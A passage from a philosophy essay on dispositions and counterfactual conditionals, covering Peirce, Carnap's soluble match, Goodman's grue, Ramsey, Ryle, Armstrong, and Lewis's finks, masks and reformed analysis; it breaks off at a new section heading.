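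Applying the maxim to the dispute about would-bes causes more trouble. A realist jeweller and a nominalist jeweller may both call the burned diamond hard, trust the same stones and make the same plans. If they expect the same experiences in every case, their disagreement begins to resemble the one over the wine. Peirce therefore has to show that it matters in practice whether would-bes are real.

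The nominalist thinks it doesn't matter how an untested diamond would have behaved. The diamonds people have tested resisted scratching, the ones they test tomorrow will too, and a law is a convenient summary of these events. In a 1903 lecture passage headed *Nominalism*, Peirce describes the medieval dispute as being over whether laws and general types "are figments of the mind or are real". He argued that they are real because we make successful predictions all the time. If a pair of dice happened to come up sixes a thousand times running, that alone would give us no reason to predict sixes on the next throw. The prediction would also need a tendency for future throws to follow the rule. He made the same point to a Harvard audience that year while holding a stone. Everyone knew that it would fall if he let go, and he argued that they could not have known this if past stones had fallen uniformly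 only by chance.

The nominalist can fairly reply that "Stones fall because they have a real tendency to fall" explains little more than "Opium causes sleep because it has a soporific power." Real would-bes do not make prediction safe either, since a tendency that has held until today might lapse tomorrow, and Peirce admits that induction from a finite number of cases can never be certain. Finally, the nominalist's regularity can include future events as well as past ones, so predicting tomorrow's scratch test requires only that the test will in fact fit the pattern.

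That last point is weaker when someone is making a decision. Suppose the glazier has one pane of glass and can cut it with the diamond or with a steel blade. She chooses the diamond because she believes the steel would ruin the pane. The steel cut never takes place, so it is not part of any regularity among actual events, past or future. If there is no fact about how it would have gone, her belief was neither right nor wrong. This seems to be the best support for Peirce's later view, and it fits his remark that the question about the diamond is whether a plan would have been wise. A nominalist could still answer that the glazier only needs a reliable rule about what to expect from diamonds and from steel, and that a rule can guide her choice without being true or false.

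## Dispositional words as rules for inference: Ramsey, Carnap, Ryle and Goodman

The glazier may need only a reliable rule about diamonds and steel, but that leaves open what such a rule is and how it applies to a blade that never touches the glass. Four philosophers worked on these questions between the late 1920s and the mid-1950s: Frank Ramsey in Cambridge, Gilbert Ryle in Oxford, the American Nelson Goodman, and Rudolf Carnap of the Vienna Circle, a group that tied the meaning of scientific sentences to how people can check them. All four distrusted hidden powers, but they differed in how much they left to convention after rejecting those powers.

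### The match that never touched water

In *Testability and Meaning*, Carnap (1936) asked whether scientists could define a word like "soluble" using only words for a test and its result. He considered the obvious definition, that a thing is soluble in water if, whenever it goes into water, it dissolves. He applied it to a wooden match that he had completely burned the day before. The match never went into water and never can, so there is no occasion on which it goes into water and fails to dissolve. The definition, read as a material conditional, therefore makes the match soluble, although Carnap knew that it was wood and that wood does not dissolve.

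A parallel definition of "insoluble" has the same problem. If a thing is insoluble when it fails to dissolve whenever it is put in water, then the match is insoluble too. Under the two definitions, the match and everything else that is never put in water are both soluble and insoluble.

Carnap concluded that no definition in terms of the test and its result could capture the word. He proposed to introduce it with a different sort of sentence, which he called a bilateral reduction sentence:

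> If x goes into water at any time t, then x is soluble if and only if x dissolves at t.

In symbols, with W for going into water, S for soluble and D for dissolving, the definition was S(x) ↔ for every t, W(x,t) → D(x,t). The reduction sentence is W(x,t) → (S(x) ↔ D(x,t)), for every x and t. Going into water is now a condition on the whole biconditional, so the sentence has consequences only for things that go into water. A sugar lump that goes in and dissolves is soluble, and a nail that goes in and stays whole is not. Carnap writes that "neither the predicate nor its negation can be attributed" to the match, which never goes into water.

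Carnap had rejected the definition because the match was plainly not soluble, but his remedy does not imply that the match was insoluble either. To reach that conclusion, he adds a law that two bodies of the same substance are either both soluble or both insoluble. Other pieces of wood have been put in water and have not dissolved, so the match was insoluble.

Carnap could instead have stipulated whether untested things have the property. Two definitions agree with the reduction sentence about everything anyone tests, but they differ on whether the match has the property.

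| Rule for using "soluble" | Verdict on the burned match |
|---|---|
| It goes into water and dissolves | Not soluble |
| It never goes into water, or it dissolves | Soluble |
| If it goes into water, it is soluble if and only if it dissolves | Undecided |
| The same, plus the law that bodies of one substance are alike in solubility | Not soluble |

Carnap thinks no scientist wants either of the first two rules. Scientists would rather leave the untested cases open until further research suggests how to settle them. Anyone who had already settled them by definition would have to withdraw the definition, whereas someone using a reduction sentence would only have to add to it. Ramsey (1931), in *Foundations of Mathematics and Other Logical Essays*, makes nearly the same point about scientific theories in general. In his toy example, a theorist could define a place to be red whenever nobody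 has observed it to be blue. Ramsey replies that we hope to find a law in the observed cases and use it to fill in the others, "not at random beforehand".

A single bilateral reduction sentence is a convention for Carnap and has no factual content. Facts enter with the results of tests, and also when several tests share one word. Physicists can measure an electric current by how far it turns a magnetic needle or by how much silver it separates out of a solution. If they use "strength of current" for both, they commit themselves to the claim that a given turn of the needle goes with a given amount of silver, and that might have been false. (Carnap's own sentence for "soluble" seems to include a small claim of this kind. It gives a thing one solubility for all time, so it rules out a thing that survives one soaking and dissolves in the next.)

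The law about substances is partly factual and partly conventional. Chemists discover it by studying things that have been put in water, for which "soluble" already has a meaning. They then apply it to the match. Carnap says that such laws are "extended by convention into a region in which the predicate had no meaning". On this view, nobody could have been right or wrong about the match's solubility before speakers adopted the convention. Carnap's position is therefore close to Peirce's of 1878, but he better explains why one arrangement is better than another. Calling the match insoluble lets chemists keep a well-tested law without exceptions.

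Carnap's view also covers the first crystal of a new substance, which Peirce's later argument did not. If no sample of a substance has ever been put in water, "soluble" neither applies to the substance nor fails to apply. Suppose that one sample of it burns on Monday and a chemist dissolves another on Tuesday. The burned sample counts as soluble from Tuesday on, although nothing happened to it in between. Carnap can reply that only what the word applies to has changed. A realist would more naturally say that the chemist discovered on Tuesday that both samples had been soluble all along.

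### From "flexes" to "flexible"

Carnap's law depends on the words "same substance", and Goodman showed how much such words can matter. *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (Goodman 1983), built around lectures he gave in London in May 1953, starts from "flexes", a word for something people can watch a thing do. Under suitable pressure, some things flex and others don't. The word "flexible" extends this division to things under no pressure, and Goodman calls this extension a projection of "flexes" from the tested cases to the others.

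On Goodman's account, someone who calls an untested strip of steel flexible is classing it with things that have bent, because of what it has in common with them, and is not describing a merely possible bending that exists alongside the actual strip. But any two things have something in common. The strip may share its alloy with strips that flexed and its colour with an iron bar that did not. Goodman therefore treated the problem of dispositions as part of the problem of induction, which is how to justify inferences from examined cases to unexamined ones.

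His most famous example makes that problem worse. He invented the word "grue". *The Effects of Goodman's Nominalist Constructionalism on his Epistemology* (Shottenkirk, 2009) quotes a definition on which the word applies to "all things examined before t just in case they are green" and to other things just in case they are blue. If t is midnight tonight, every emerald examined so far is green and therefore also grue. The definition sorts stones by when somebody examines them, so it doesn't require any stone to change colour at midnight. These observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but anyone who relies on the second will expect an emerald first examined tomorrow to be blue.

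In the eighteenth century, David Hume worried that a regularity in past experience might not continue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Goodman's Aesthetics* explains that Goodman added a problem with the regularities themselves. Whether the emeralds show a regularity in colour, and which one, depends on the words people use to sort them.

The same trick works on Carnap's match. Call a thing "sugwood" if it is sugar and goes into water at some time, or if it is wood and never does. Every piece of sugwood that has gone into water has dissolved. The burned match was wood and never went into water, so it was sugwood. If sugwood counts as a substance, Carnap's law implies that the match was soluble.

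People who project "grue" can expect to be proved wrong tomorrow, when the first new emerald turns out green, but those who project "sugwood" never will be, because wood that goes into water is by definition not sugwood. This is a very good example for a conventionalist, since the two ways of extending "soluble" agree about every test that will ever take place. But "sugwood" would be useless to a boatbuilder. To apply it to a plank, she would have to know whether the plank will ever get wet, and if it will, a generalisation about sugwood doesn't apply to it.

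Goodman's answer is that "green" is better entrenched than "grue". People have used "green" in many past predictions and "grue" in hardly any. When two hypotheses fit the record equally well but conflict over new cases, he tells us to keep the one with the better entrenched words. What the tested things did remains a fact, and a hypothesis that has failed a test is rejected however familiar its words are. But which similarities carry over to untested things depends partly on how people have talked, so convention enters through the history of a language without anybody having to make a choice.

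Many philosophers have found Goodman's appeal to entrenchment unsatisfying. The article *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* argues that entrenchment does not solve the riddle. One worry is that entrenchment might be an accident of language. The success of predictions that used "green" doesn't explain why the word became entrenched, because until tonight the same predictions would have come true with "grue" in its place. A better explanation might be that people have had many chances to adopt words like "grue" with earlier dates in them, and would have made false predictions each time a date passed. That explanation doesn't help with "sugwood", which has no date.

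Norton (2003), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, argues that Goodman's riddle loses what is supposed to be new in it because his argument depends on a perfect symmetry between the two vocabularies. With a partner word "bleen", which swaps the colours, a native speaker of the other language could define "green" as "grue if examined before t, and otherwise bleen", and object that *our* word is the one with a date in it. If Norton is right, the old difficulty of justifying any step beyond the evidence remains, but there is less reason to think that only past usage can favour "green".

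### The cake that nobody eats

Hume traced predictions to habit. When one kind of event has often followed another, the mind passes from the first to the idea of the second. Goodman called this answer "refreshingly non-cosmic" and defended it against critics who said it explained only where predictions come from. In *General Propositions and Causality*, written in 1929, Ramsey had already made habit part of what it is to hold a general belief.

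"Everyone in Cambridge voted" is short for a long list of particular statements that could be checked, but "Arsenic is poisonous" covers endless doses that nobody will ever meet. Ramsey compared particular beliefs to a map that people steer by, and said an endless map would be no use because "our journey is over before we need its remoter parts". He therefore took the sentence about arsenic to be a rule for judging, roughly "If I meet some arsenic, I shall regard it as poisonous". He called such rules variable hypotheticals. To hold one is to be ready to state it and to have a habit of forming the matching belief about each case one meets. Someone else can refuse to adopt the rule, but according to Ramsey nobody can negate it, because it is not strictly a proposition.

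Ramsey applied this to a man who has a cake and decides not to eat it because he thinks it would make him ill. We think he is wrong, but afterwards everyone agrees that he did not eat the cake and was not ill. If his belief was the material conditional "either I don't eat it or I am ill", it was true. "Since he thinks nothing false," Ramsey asks, "why do we dispute with him or condemn him?"

Before the man decides, he and his critics differ in how strongly they expect him to fall ill, supposing he eats the cake. Afterwards they differ only in the rules they would apply to any such case. The encyclopedia article *Ramsey test* quotes a footnote in which Ramsey says that once someone is certain that p is false, "If p, will q?" means nothing to them except as a question about what follows from certain laws or hypotheses. In *Ramsey's Lost Counterfactual*, Sisti finds a more detailed version of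 the same account in a note Ramsey wrote a year earlier.

This leaves much to argue about. Misak (2026), in *Reclaiming Pluralism from the Truth Pluralist*, imagines that she baked the cake carefully, with the finest ingredients, for a man with no allergies. His worry was irrational if he knew all this and merely mistaken if he did not. The parties can also disagree about which facts to hold fixed. In Ramsey's example of a game of bridge, when we ask what would have happened if a player had acted differently, we may use the actual position of every card or only the probabilities as they looked from the player's seat. As with Peirce's question about the man who gave in to temptation, people can choose which question they mean and make that clear.

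*Ryle on Hypotheticals* (2022) explains that on Ramsey's view two people with opposite rules can genuinely disagree, because a case may turn up that proves one of them right. The uneaten cake will not show who is right, but the rules also cover other cakes that somebody may eat.

Ramsey then imagines that the whole human race has always believed that strawberries cause stomach-ache and has never eaten any. All their beliefs of the form "if I eat strawberries I shall have a pain" are then true as material conditionals. Ramsey denies that it is a fact that they would have felt no pain if they had eaten some. He calls this only "a consequence of my rule", and says the fact is that he himself has eaten strawberries without any pain.

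His reason is that if such conditionals stated facts, then "If he had shuffled the cards, he would have dealt himself the ace" would have to be definitely true or false, which he considers absurd. This argument proves less than he wants, because the later Peirce believed in real would-bes without thinking that every such question has an answer. A realist can therefore say there is a fact about the strawberries, which have a steady effect on people, but not about the cards.

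Ramsey did not think the choice between rules was arbitrary. He borrowed from Peirce the idea that long enough investigation will lead everyone to the same system, and he faulted the strawberry abstainers for not experimenting, though he saw that they wouldn't bother because they thought they already knew the result. But since the abstainers never investigate, the claim that investigation would have corrected them is another claim about something that does not happen. On Ramsey's account, that claim too must follow from his rule. He can say this consistently, but then his criticism rests on what other people have found out about strawberries, and in a world where nobody ever tastes one, there are no such people.

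Scholars disagree about whether Ramsey's rules can be true. Misak thinks they can, because Ramsey judges all beliefs by how well they guide action. She contrasts her reading with an expressivist one, on which stating a rule expresses an attitude and does not describe anything. Ramsey flatly denies that the strawberry conditional is a fact, which seems to favour the expressivist reading. But he also says that Peirce's notion of truth applies to "the true scientific system", though not to statements of fact. A rule that belonged to that system could be true in Peirce's sense without reporting anything that happened.

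### Ryle's inference tickets

Ryle (1949), in *The Concept of Mind*, applied a similar idea to statements about individual things and people. He compared a law to a season ticket because it licenses its holder to infer one statement of fact from another, for example "this patient has the bacteria" from "this patient has the disease". "This lump of sugar is soluble" works the same way but covers only one lump. It permits anyone who learns that the lump is in water, at any place or time, to infer that it is dissolving. People can also use it to explain why the lump has disappeared or to decide how to sweeten tea. The sugar is soluble even if nobody ever puts it in water, just as a season ticket is valid for journeys its holder never makes.

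Ryle treats "he knows French" as a ticket for inference. Someone who has the ticket may infer from a man's reading a French telegram that he understood it. On Ryle's account the sentence does not report any process inside the man, so it can be true while he is asleep. Peirce's drafts contain much the same example. Ryle wanted to get rid of the picture of the mind as a hidden place where special events go on. He compares the mistake to treating force as a hidden agency, which he says the physical sciences had already stopped doing.

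Ryle considers the objection that a potentiality is nothing actual, so a statement about one seems to have nothing to be true of. He accepts that this refutes anyone who thinks that words like "could" and "would" report what he calls "limbo facts". But he thinks that sentences have many uses besides reporting facts, and that one of them is to license inferences. Unlike Ramsey, he still calls laws and dispositional statements true or false, but he denies that they are true in the way that "the sugar is dissolving now" is true.

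Convention has a small part in this account. "Knows French" is vague, and we don't withdraw the description just because a man fails to answer in French when he is drunk or in a panic, or mistranslates a highly technical treatise. How many failures we tolerate is partly up to us. An inference ticket can also expire, as in Ryle's example of rubber that "began to lose its elasticity last summer". Carnap's reduction sentence would have to be changed to allow for this, because it classifies a thing once for all time.

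Ryle also denies that people derive dispositional statements from laws. In general, he says, they first learn that this bird and that bird lay eggs and have feathers, and only later learn that all feathered creatures lay eggs. He may be right about how people learn, but the order must be different for something nobody has tested. Nobody observed the burned match in water, so an inference ticket for it can only come from observations of other pieces of wood. To get one, Ryle needs something like Carnap's law, and with it an answer to Goodman's question about which things count as similar.

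### What licenses a ticket

The Australian philosopher D. M. Armstrong, who discussed Ryle in *A Materialist Theory of the Mind* (1968), objected that something must justify an inference ticket. Anyone can propose a ticket that permits inferring "this match is dissolving" from "this match is in water". Ryle would call that ticket false. But the match is never put in water, so no failed inference shows that the ticket is false. Armstrong thought that something about the match itself must make it false, and he looked for this in the match's inner structure.

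To use Ryle's example of rubber, suppose that a rubber band stretches normally in May, lies in a drawer until August, and then burns. We want to say that it lost its elasticity in June, but nobody pulled it in June or afterwards, so it never failed to stretch. If the inference ticket expired in June, it is natural to ask what changed in the band, and "the ticket expired" seems to describe the result of the change rather than the change itself.

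Ryle had anticipated the general complaint. Some people, he says, think that bacteriologists cannot infer bacteria from diseases unless an invisible bond connects the two, just as trains cannot run without rails. He answers that these people believe in the bond only because the ordinary inferences work. Their inference from that success to the bond would then need a second bond to support it, and so on without end. The first bond would also be useless, since it would entitle bacteriologists only to make predictions that they already know they are entitled to make.

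A defender of Ryle can add that evidence and laws are enough to license an inference ticket. Other bands from the same factory have gone stiff after the same time in a warm drawer, which is a good reason to say that this band would not have stretched in July. The speaker need not know anything about a hidden state, because the law applies to the band on the basis of its material, its age and where it was kept, which anyone can check. Carnap can likewise call the match insoluble on the ground that it was made of wood.

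This is a good answer if Armstrong's question is what entitles a speaker to make the claim. He can reply that he was asking what makes the claim true, and evidence about other bands does not obviously make it true of this one. The law is supposed to connect them, but Ryle says that a law is itself an inference ticket, Ramsey says that it is a rule for judging, and Carnap says that speakers extend it to untested things by convention. If any of them is right, the inference about this rubber band is backed only by another rule or by a convention. Ryle would not have been troubled by this, because people check such rules in the cases they do test.

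Ryle's argument about the rails works only against rails that people can discover solely through the inferences the rails are supposed to support. A chemist can examine a rubber band without pulling it, find that its long molecules have become more tightly linked, and conclude that it will no longer stretch, even if it is new and every other band in the box is still elastic. She has found something in the band that lets her correct the inference ticket, which she would have had no reason to do from the record of other bands.

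## The inner structure of a thing as what makes the claim true

A chemist who examines a rubber band's molecules can tell that it will no longer stretch, although nobody has pulled it. Realists usually hold that the state of the molecules also makes it true that the band would not stretch, whether or not a chemist ever looks.

### The argument from a difference

Suppose two identical machines in the same room are ready to pull two rubber bands with the same force, and one band would stretch while the other would snap. Since the machines and the room are alike, the bands must differ. They differ before the machines start, and they would still differ if a power cut kept the machines from ever starting. So even if a band is never tested, something in it makes a claim about how it would behave true or false.

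Philosophers call this feature the categorical basis of the disposition. In a rubber band it is how the long molecules link up, in a diamond it is the crystal lattice, and in an AI model it is presumably the parameters.

In *Three theses about dispositions*, Prior, Pargetter and Jackson (1982) argued that every disposition has a basis that would help to cause its manifestation. Their argument, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, assumes that earlier conditions and the laws of nature together determine everything that happens. When somebody knocks an object, the conditions beforehand therefore determine whether it breaks. If it does not break, it is not fragile, and if it does, something about those conditions was enough to cause the breaking. For dispositions that involve chance, they require only that the basis be enough to give the manifestation the right probability.

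This argument assumes that a fragile thing would always break if struck, which is false. The American philosopher David Lewis, in *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), does not think the mistake matters much, because fragile things mostly do break when struck, and those breakings need causes.

The laws of nature raise a more serious difficulty. In *Must Dispositions Have a Basis?*, Hoffman defends the claim that a physical object necessarily has its dispositions in virtue of some intrinsic characteristic, roughly one that belongs to the object itself and not to its surroundings. J. L. Mackie had objected that two objects could have the same intrinsic properties but different dispositions. Lewis accepts that this is possible if the objects obey different laws. Under other laws, an exact copy of a fragile glass might bend when struck and spring back. So unless the laws follow from the nature of the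 glass's structure, the structure and the laws together make it true that the glass would break if struck.

Even with this qualification, the argument deals with the invented word "sugwood" better than Carnap's law about substances did. Suppose two matches have exactly the same inner structure. One falls into a puddle and does not dissolve, while the other burns without ever getting wet. Anyone who counts sugwood as a substance has to say that the dry match was soluble and the wet one was not, even though the matches do not differ internally. Being sugwood is not an intrinsic property, because whether a piece of wood is sugwood depends on whether it ever goes into water.

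### Is the disposition the structure, or something else?

Armstrong had objected that something in the match must make a bad inference ticket false, and he concluded that a disposition is identical to its basis. He reasoned that brittleness is by definition whatever property plays a certain causal role, such as making a glass shatter when struck. Scientists discover that a particular microstructure plays this role in glass, so the brittleness of glass is that microstructure. Similarly, the person who stole the spoons may turn out to be the butler, although somebody else could have stolen them. A different microstructure could likewise have made glass brittle.

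Armstrong also disliked the idea that a glass left on its shelf for ever has a further property, fragility, that refers to a shattering that never happens. He thought "fragile" is only a convenient way to talk about the microstructure and the laws that let us infer that the glass would shatter if struck. This sounds like Ryle's view, but Armstrong adds that the microstructure and the laws make the inference a good one.

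Prior, Pargetter and Jackson replied that a disposition and its basis must be distinct. Some things are fragile because their atoms have an irregular structure and others because the bonds between their molecules are weak. If fragility were identical to each of these bases, the two bases would be identical to each other, which they are not. They preferred the view that fragility is the property of having some property or other that would cause breaking. A wine glass and a china cup can both be fragile in this sense even if their microstructures have little in common.

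An unwelcome consequence of their view is that fragility never causes anything to break. The blow and the microstructure are enough to cause the breaking, so "there is nothing left for any other properties of the object to do". Lewis leans towards their side but rejects this conclusion. He suggests that the glass's having that microstructure and its being fragile are the same event, which helps to cause the breaking. He admits that this is complicated and contentious. Stephen Mumford offered a similar compromise in 1998, holding that each instance of a disposition is identical with an instance of its basis, although fragility in general is not identical with any one structure.

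Other philosophers, including George Molnar, Alexander Bird and, in his later work, Mumford, deny that a disposition always needs a further structure. They call a disposition that needs none a power. Their main argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia describes it, comes from physics. Physicists characterise an electron's charge and spin by how the electron behaves, and experiments suggest that electrons have no parts. There are no smaller components to explain why an electron is disposed to repel other electrons, so it seems not to have this disposition in virtue of anything else. Peirce's would-bes closely resemble these powers, since he denied that a would-be consists in any series of events.

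Neil Williams has objected that a particle without parts could still have properties that are not dispositions. Physicists learn about particles by bombarding them and watching how they react, so they naturally describe only the reactions. This seems a fair objection to the claim that physics has discovered bare powers. But it gives no positive reason to believe in the hidden properties, although Williams thinks there is a metaphysical one.

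Everyone in this dispute agrees that a diamond or a rubber band has an inner structure, but they disagree about how that structure makes claims about what the thing would do true. Armstrong thinks the same lattice could have behaved quite differently under different laws. Bird thinks the fundamental properties of matter could not have produced different behaviour and still been the same properties. On his view, negative charge would not be negative charge if it did not make particles repel one another, and the law of electrical repulsion just describes what charge is. Molnar agrees about charge but makes an exception for properties of place and time.

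### When the disposition and the conditional come apart

Since the 1990s, most philosophers have thought that a series of examples refutes the simplest account of dispositions, on which "this glass is fragile" just means "this glass would break if someone struck it".

C. B. Martin published the most famous one in 1994. For the purposes of his example, a wire is live if it is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. Martin connects a dead wire to a machine that he calls an electro-fink, which makes the wire live as soon as a conductor touches it. The conditional "if a conductor touched this wire, it would conduct" is then true. But nothing is touching the wire, so it is still dead, and the claim that it has the disposition is false. (A training method that gives an AI model the very skill that it is supposed to reveal would raise a similar problem.)

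Martin's machine can also run on a reverse cycle, in which it is connected to a live wire and makes the wire dead as soon as a conductor touches it. The wire then has the disposition, but the conditional is false. Schrenk (2010), in *Antidotes for Dispositional Essentialism*, says that the conditional is neither sufficient nor necessary for the disposition.

One objection is that no real machine reacts instantly, so some current would flow before the wire went dead. Lewis answers by changing the manifestation from any flow of current to a flow that lasts long enough to electrocute a person. An ordinary fast circuit-breaker can then act as the fink, because it stops the current before it has flowed that long.

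In an example Mark Johnston published in 1992, a glass in protective packing is still fragile, even though the conditional "if it were struck, it would break" is false. Unlike a fink, the packing leaves the glass's molecules as they were and only stops the blow from having its usual effect. Johnston calls this masking.

Bird's antidote case, from 1998, raises the same problem after the stimulus has arrived. In *Teleological Dispositions*, Kroll (2017) describes a person who has swallowed poison and can still take an antidote, which stops the poison from doing any more damage. If she would take it in time, the conditional "if she swallowed this poison, it would kill her" is false, even though the poison is disposed to kill people who swallow it.

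A mimic works in the opposite direction. Lewis borrows a story, more or less, from Daniel Nolan about a man who hates styrofoam. A styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when struck, and whenever this man hears the sound, he comes and tears the dish apart. While he is within earshot, the dish would end up broken if someone struck it. The usual verdict is that the dish is not fragile, so the conditional is true even though the dish lacks the disposition.

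The analysis could be revised to define a fragile thing as one that would break if struck in normal conditions. This requires specifying which conditions are normal without simply ruling out every case in which a fragile thing survives. Otherwise the definition fits everything, because anything would break if struck except in the cases where it wouldn't.

Lewis imagines a sorcerer who is fond of a glass and has resolved to cast a spell to toughen it if anyone ever strikes it. He has not yet done anything to the glass, so it is the same inside as an unguarded one from the same production line. Yet if someone struck both, only the unguarded glass would break. A difference in how two things would behave therefore shows an inner difference only when their surroundings are the same. Lewis concludes that the two glasses are equally fragile, and that whatever protects the sorcerer's glass is a disposition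 of the sorcerer.

### Lewis's reformed analysis

Lewis did not give up on conditionals. He made the conditional describe what the basis would do, so that a fink could no longer interfere by changing the basis. On his analysis, a thing x is disposed at a time t to give response r to stimulus s if and only if there is a property B that meets all the following conditions:

1. *x already has B at t.* This excludes a tough glass that a hostile sorcerer would weaken at the moment of the blow. The glass would break, but it has no basis for breaking yet.
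2. *B is intrinsic to x.* Lewis's example is Willie, a weakling and a pacifist with a very big brother who is neither. Anyone who bothers Willie will come to grief, but the disposition to hurt them belongs to the brother.
3. *The conditional supposes that s happens at t and that x keeps B until some later time t′.* The friendly sorcerer would remove the basis of his glass's fragility, so we ask what would happen if the basis stayed. It has to stay long enough for the whole process of breaking to finish.
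4. *Under that supposition, s and x's having B would together cause r.* Without this condition B could be the colour of the glass, which it would also keep.
5. *They would be a complete cause of r as far as x's own intrinsic properties go.* Suppose that breaking requires two properties, and that the glass has one and would gain the other only when someone struck it. The property that it has would be part of the cause, but the glass is not yet fragile.

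We suppose only that x keeps B, not that nothing inside the glass changes, because a glass that stayed exactly as it was when struck would not bend or vibrate, and so would not break. Lewis remarks that such a glass would astonish any observer who knew enough physics.

Lewis's analysis gives the right answer about both sorcerers but has trouble with the packed glass, which would keep its microstructure throughout the blow and still not break. The glass therefore does not meet his conditions for being disposed to break when struck.

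Lewis suspects that this is only a matter of "book-keeping". We can say that a poison is disposed to kill anyone who swallows it and that an antidote masks this disposition, or, more carefully, that the poison is disposed to kill anyone who swallows it *without the antidote*. He prefers the more careful description. The same kind of description works for the packed glass, which would break if someone struck it without its packing.

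This reply fits badly with his use of the sorcerer, where he insists that two glasses that are alike inside have the same dispositions. An unpacked glass with the same microstructure is disposed to break when struck. If the packed glass is not, the packing has changed its dispositions without changing anything inside the glass. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out this tension, which seems real. Schlosser, in *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised*, argues that a reformulated analysis can avoid the problem.

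Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen use Lewis's kind of reply to save the simple analysis instead. They say the packed glass is not disposed to break when struck, but only to break when struck without packing. They treat finks and mimics the same way, which is tidier than Lewis's mixture of methods. In *Improving Bird's antidotes* (2003), Choi holds that Bird's cases do succeed if we also assume that dispositions are intrinsic.

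That assumption is open to question. Sydney Shoemaker pointed out that a key can lose its disposition to open his front door without changing at all, if someone replaces the lock. One can reply that the key was disposed to open locks of a certain type, and still is. But McKitrick has other examples, including weight, visibility and vulnerability, which are hard to explain away entirely. A city becomes more vulnerable when its allies leave, even if nothing in the city changes. Perhaps how much a thing's surroundings count depends on the word, with "fragile" describing the thing by itself and "vulnerable" describing it together with its surroundings.

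Lewis's treatment of mimics supports this. He proposes that "fragile" covers only things that would break by a certain direct and standard process, which leaves out the styrofoam dish. Other words, such as "lethal", also cover indirect processes. In his slightly simplified account, HIV kills by weakening the body's defences so that other infections do the damage, yet everyone still calls it a lethal virus. The other infections play the same part as the man who tears up the dish.

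### A suitable proportion of cases

Another response to the examples is to specify the circumstances precisely, so that "fragile" means, say, that a thing would break if it fell one metre, on Earth, through ordinary air, onto a surface of a certain hardness. Manley and Wasserman (2008), in *On linking dispositions and conditionals*, argue that even conditionals tailored to avoid finks and masks face further problems. Vetter, in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, describes one of their examples, a sturdy concrete block with an "Achilles' heel". It survives heavy blows, but if it lands on one particular corner at the right angle and with the right force, a chain reaction breaks it. If the conditional specified that exact fall, the block would count as fragile. Conversely, a crystal glass may survive the specified fall, and so not count as fragile, even though it would break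 in nearly all others. A single conditional also cannot explain how one glass can be more fragile than another, since a conditional is either true or false.

Manley and Wasserman therefore replace the single conditional with many. They propose that a thing is disposed to do M in circumstances C if it would do M in a suitable proportion of the specific ways C could come about. A fragile glass would break in many possible falls, and a more fragile one would break in more. The packed glass counts as fragile because most possible blows involve no packing.

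| Case | Usual verdict | Simple conditional | Lewis's analysis | Manley and Wasserman's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tough glass that a sorcerer would weaken | Not fragile | Fragile | Not fragile | Not fragile |
| Fragile glass that a sorcerer would toughen | Fragile | Not fragile | Fragile | Fragile |
| Packed glass | Fragile | Not fragile | Not fragile | Fragile |
| Styrofoam dish near the man who hates it | Not fragile | Fragile | Fragile, unless the word requires a standard process | Not fragile |

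Chance raises a further problem. Vetter imagines an object that has a 99 per cent chance of breaking in every possible fall. It is surely fragile. But if "would" means that it breaks in all the relevant possible outcomes of a fall, there is no fall in which it *would* break. She suggests counting complete possible histories, which include the outcome of the fall, instead of types of fall. The object breaks in about 99 per cent of these histories. Hájek claims in *Minkish dispositions* that dispositions which a thing might fail to show are entirely familiar, and that they refute both the simple analysis and Lewis's.

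A proportion of possible cases is also hard to define. There are infinitely many heights below one metre and infinitely many between one and ten metres, and mathematicians can pair the two sets off exactly, so counting the cases gives no proportion. Somebody has to decide how much weight to give each sort of case, and very different weights would seem reasonable for the same cup in an astronaut's kitchen and in a child's.

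Manley and Wasserman hold that what counts as a "suitable" proportion also varies, depending partly on the circumstances C and partly on the speaker's context. A removal firm may call a television fragile if it would break in one fall out of ten, while an army buying field radios may call a radio fragile if it would break in one fall out of a thousand. The firm and the army can therefore describe the same device differently without disagreeing about what it would do.

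### How much the structure settles

In 1878 Peirce wrongly denied that hard and soft things differ before they are tested. An untested diamond has a crystal lattice that wax lacks, whatever anyone says about it.

But the disputes over masks show that people can agree about the structure and still disagree about the disposition. Choi and Bird could examine the same packed glass, agree about its molecules and packing, and agree that a blow would break it only if someone unpacked it first. They would still disagree about whether it is disposed to break when struck. Learning more about the glass seems unlikely to help, and Lewis may be right that much of this is book-keeping. Which structures count, which surroundings to include and how many cases are enough can all be matters of choice, but once speakers have made these choices, they cannot also choose whether the glass meets the standard.

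This supports much of the realist's view, but it relies on facts about what would happen in each case. Lewis uses "would" to define what makes a property a basis, and Manley and Wasserman use it to describe each possible fall. So neither Lewis nor Manley and Wasserman explain what makes it true that this glass would break in this particular fall.

A follower of Ramsey or Carnap can accept that the burned rubber band had tightly linked molecules, that bands with such molecules have snapped whenever people pulled them, and that the links explain why. But he can reply that these facts all concern what actually happened, and that "the burned band would have snapped too" applies a well-supported rule rather than stating an extra fact.

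Some realists have made this reply easier. Many who share Armstrong's view of structure hold that the nature of a categorical property doesn't limit how things that have it behave. If so, the links between the molecules don't by themselves require the band to snap. To explain why it would snap, Armstrong adds laws, which are real relations between properties that make some properties bring others with them. Bird adds powers instead. Both add something to the world beyond what actually happens, which is what the opponent refuses to accept.

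A realist can also hold that there are facts about what would have happened without adding them to the facts about actual structure and laws. The average height of a class is not a further fact on top of the pupils' heights, but one can still get it wrong. Similarly, if the band's actual structure and the actual laws together imply that it would have snapped, then the claim that it would have stretched is false, even if the laws are only regularities in what happens. So even if the opponent is right that there is no extra fact about what would have happened, it doesn't follow that there is no fact at all.

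This answer works only if the regularities cover a band that nobody pulls. "Every such band that anyone pulls snaps" does not cover it. If a law holds because of what linked molecules are, or because some real relation ties them to snapping, it covers the burned band too. If a law only summarises the pulls that took place, the realist can still point out that the burned band was the same inside as the ones that snapped. But Carnap could accept that as a good reason for adopting a convention.

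## Whether every question about what would have happened has an answer

Hardly anyone doubts that the burned rubber band would have snapped, though people disagree about what makes that true. But nobody can say whether a coin that was never tossed would have landed heads, and there may be no fact to know. A realist could hold that only the question about the band has an answer, but then needs an account of "would" that explains the difference.

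### The closest possible worlds

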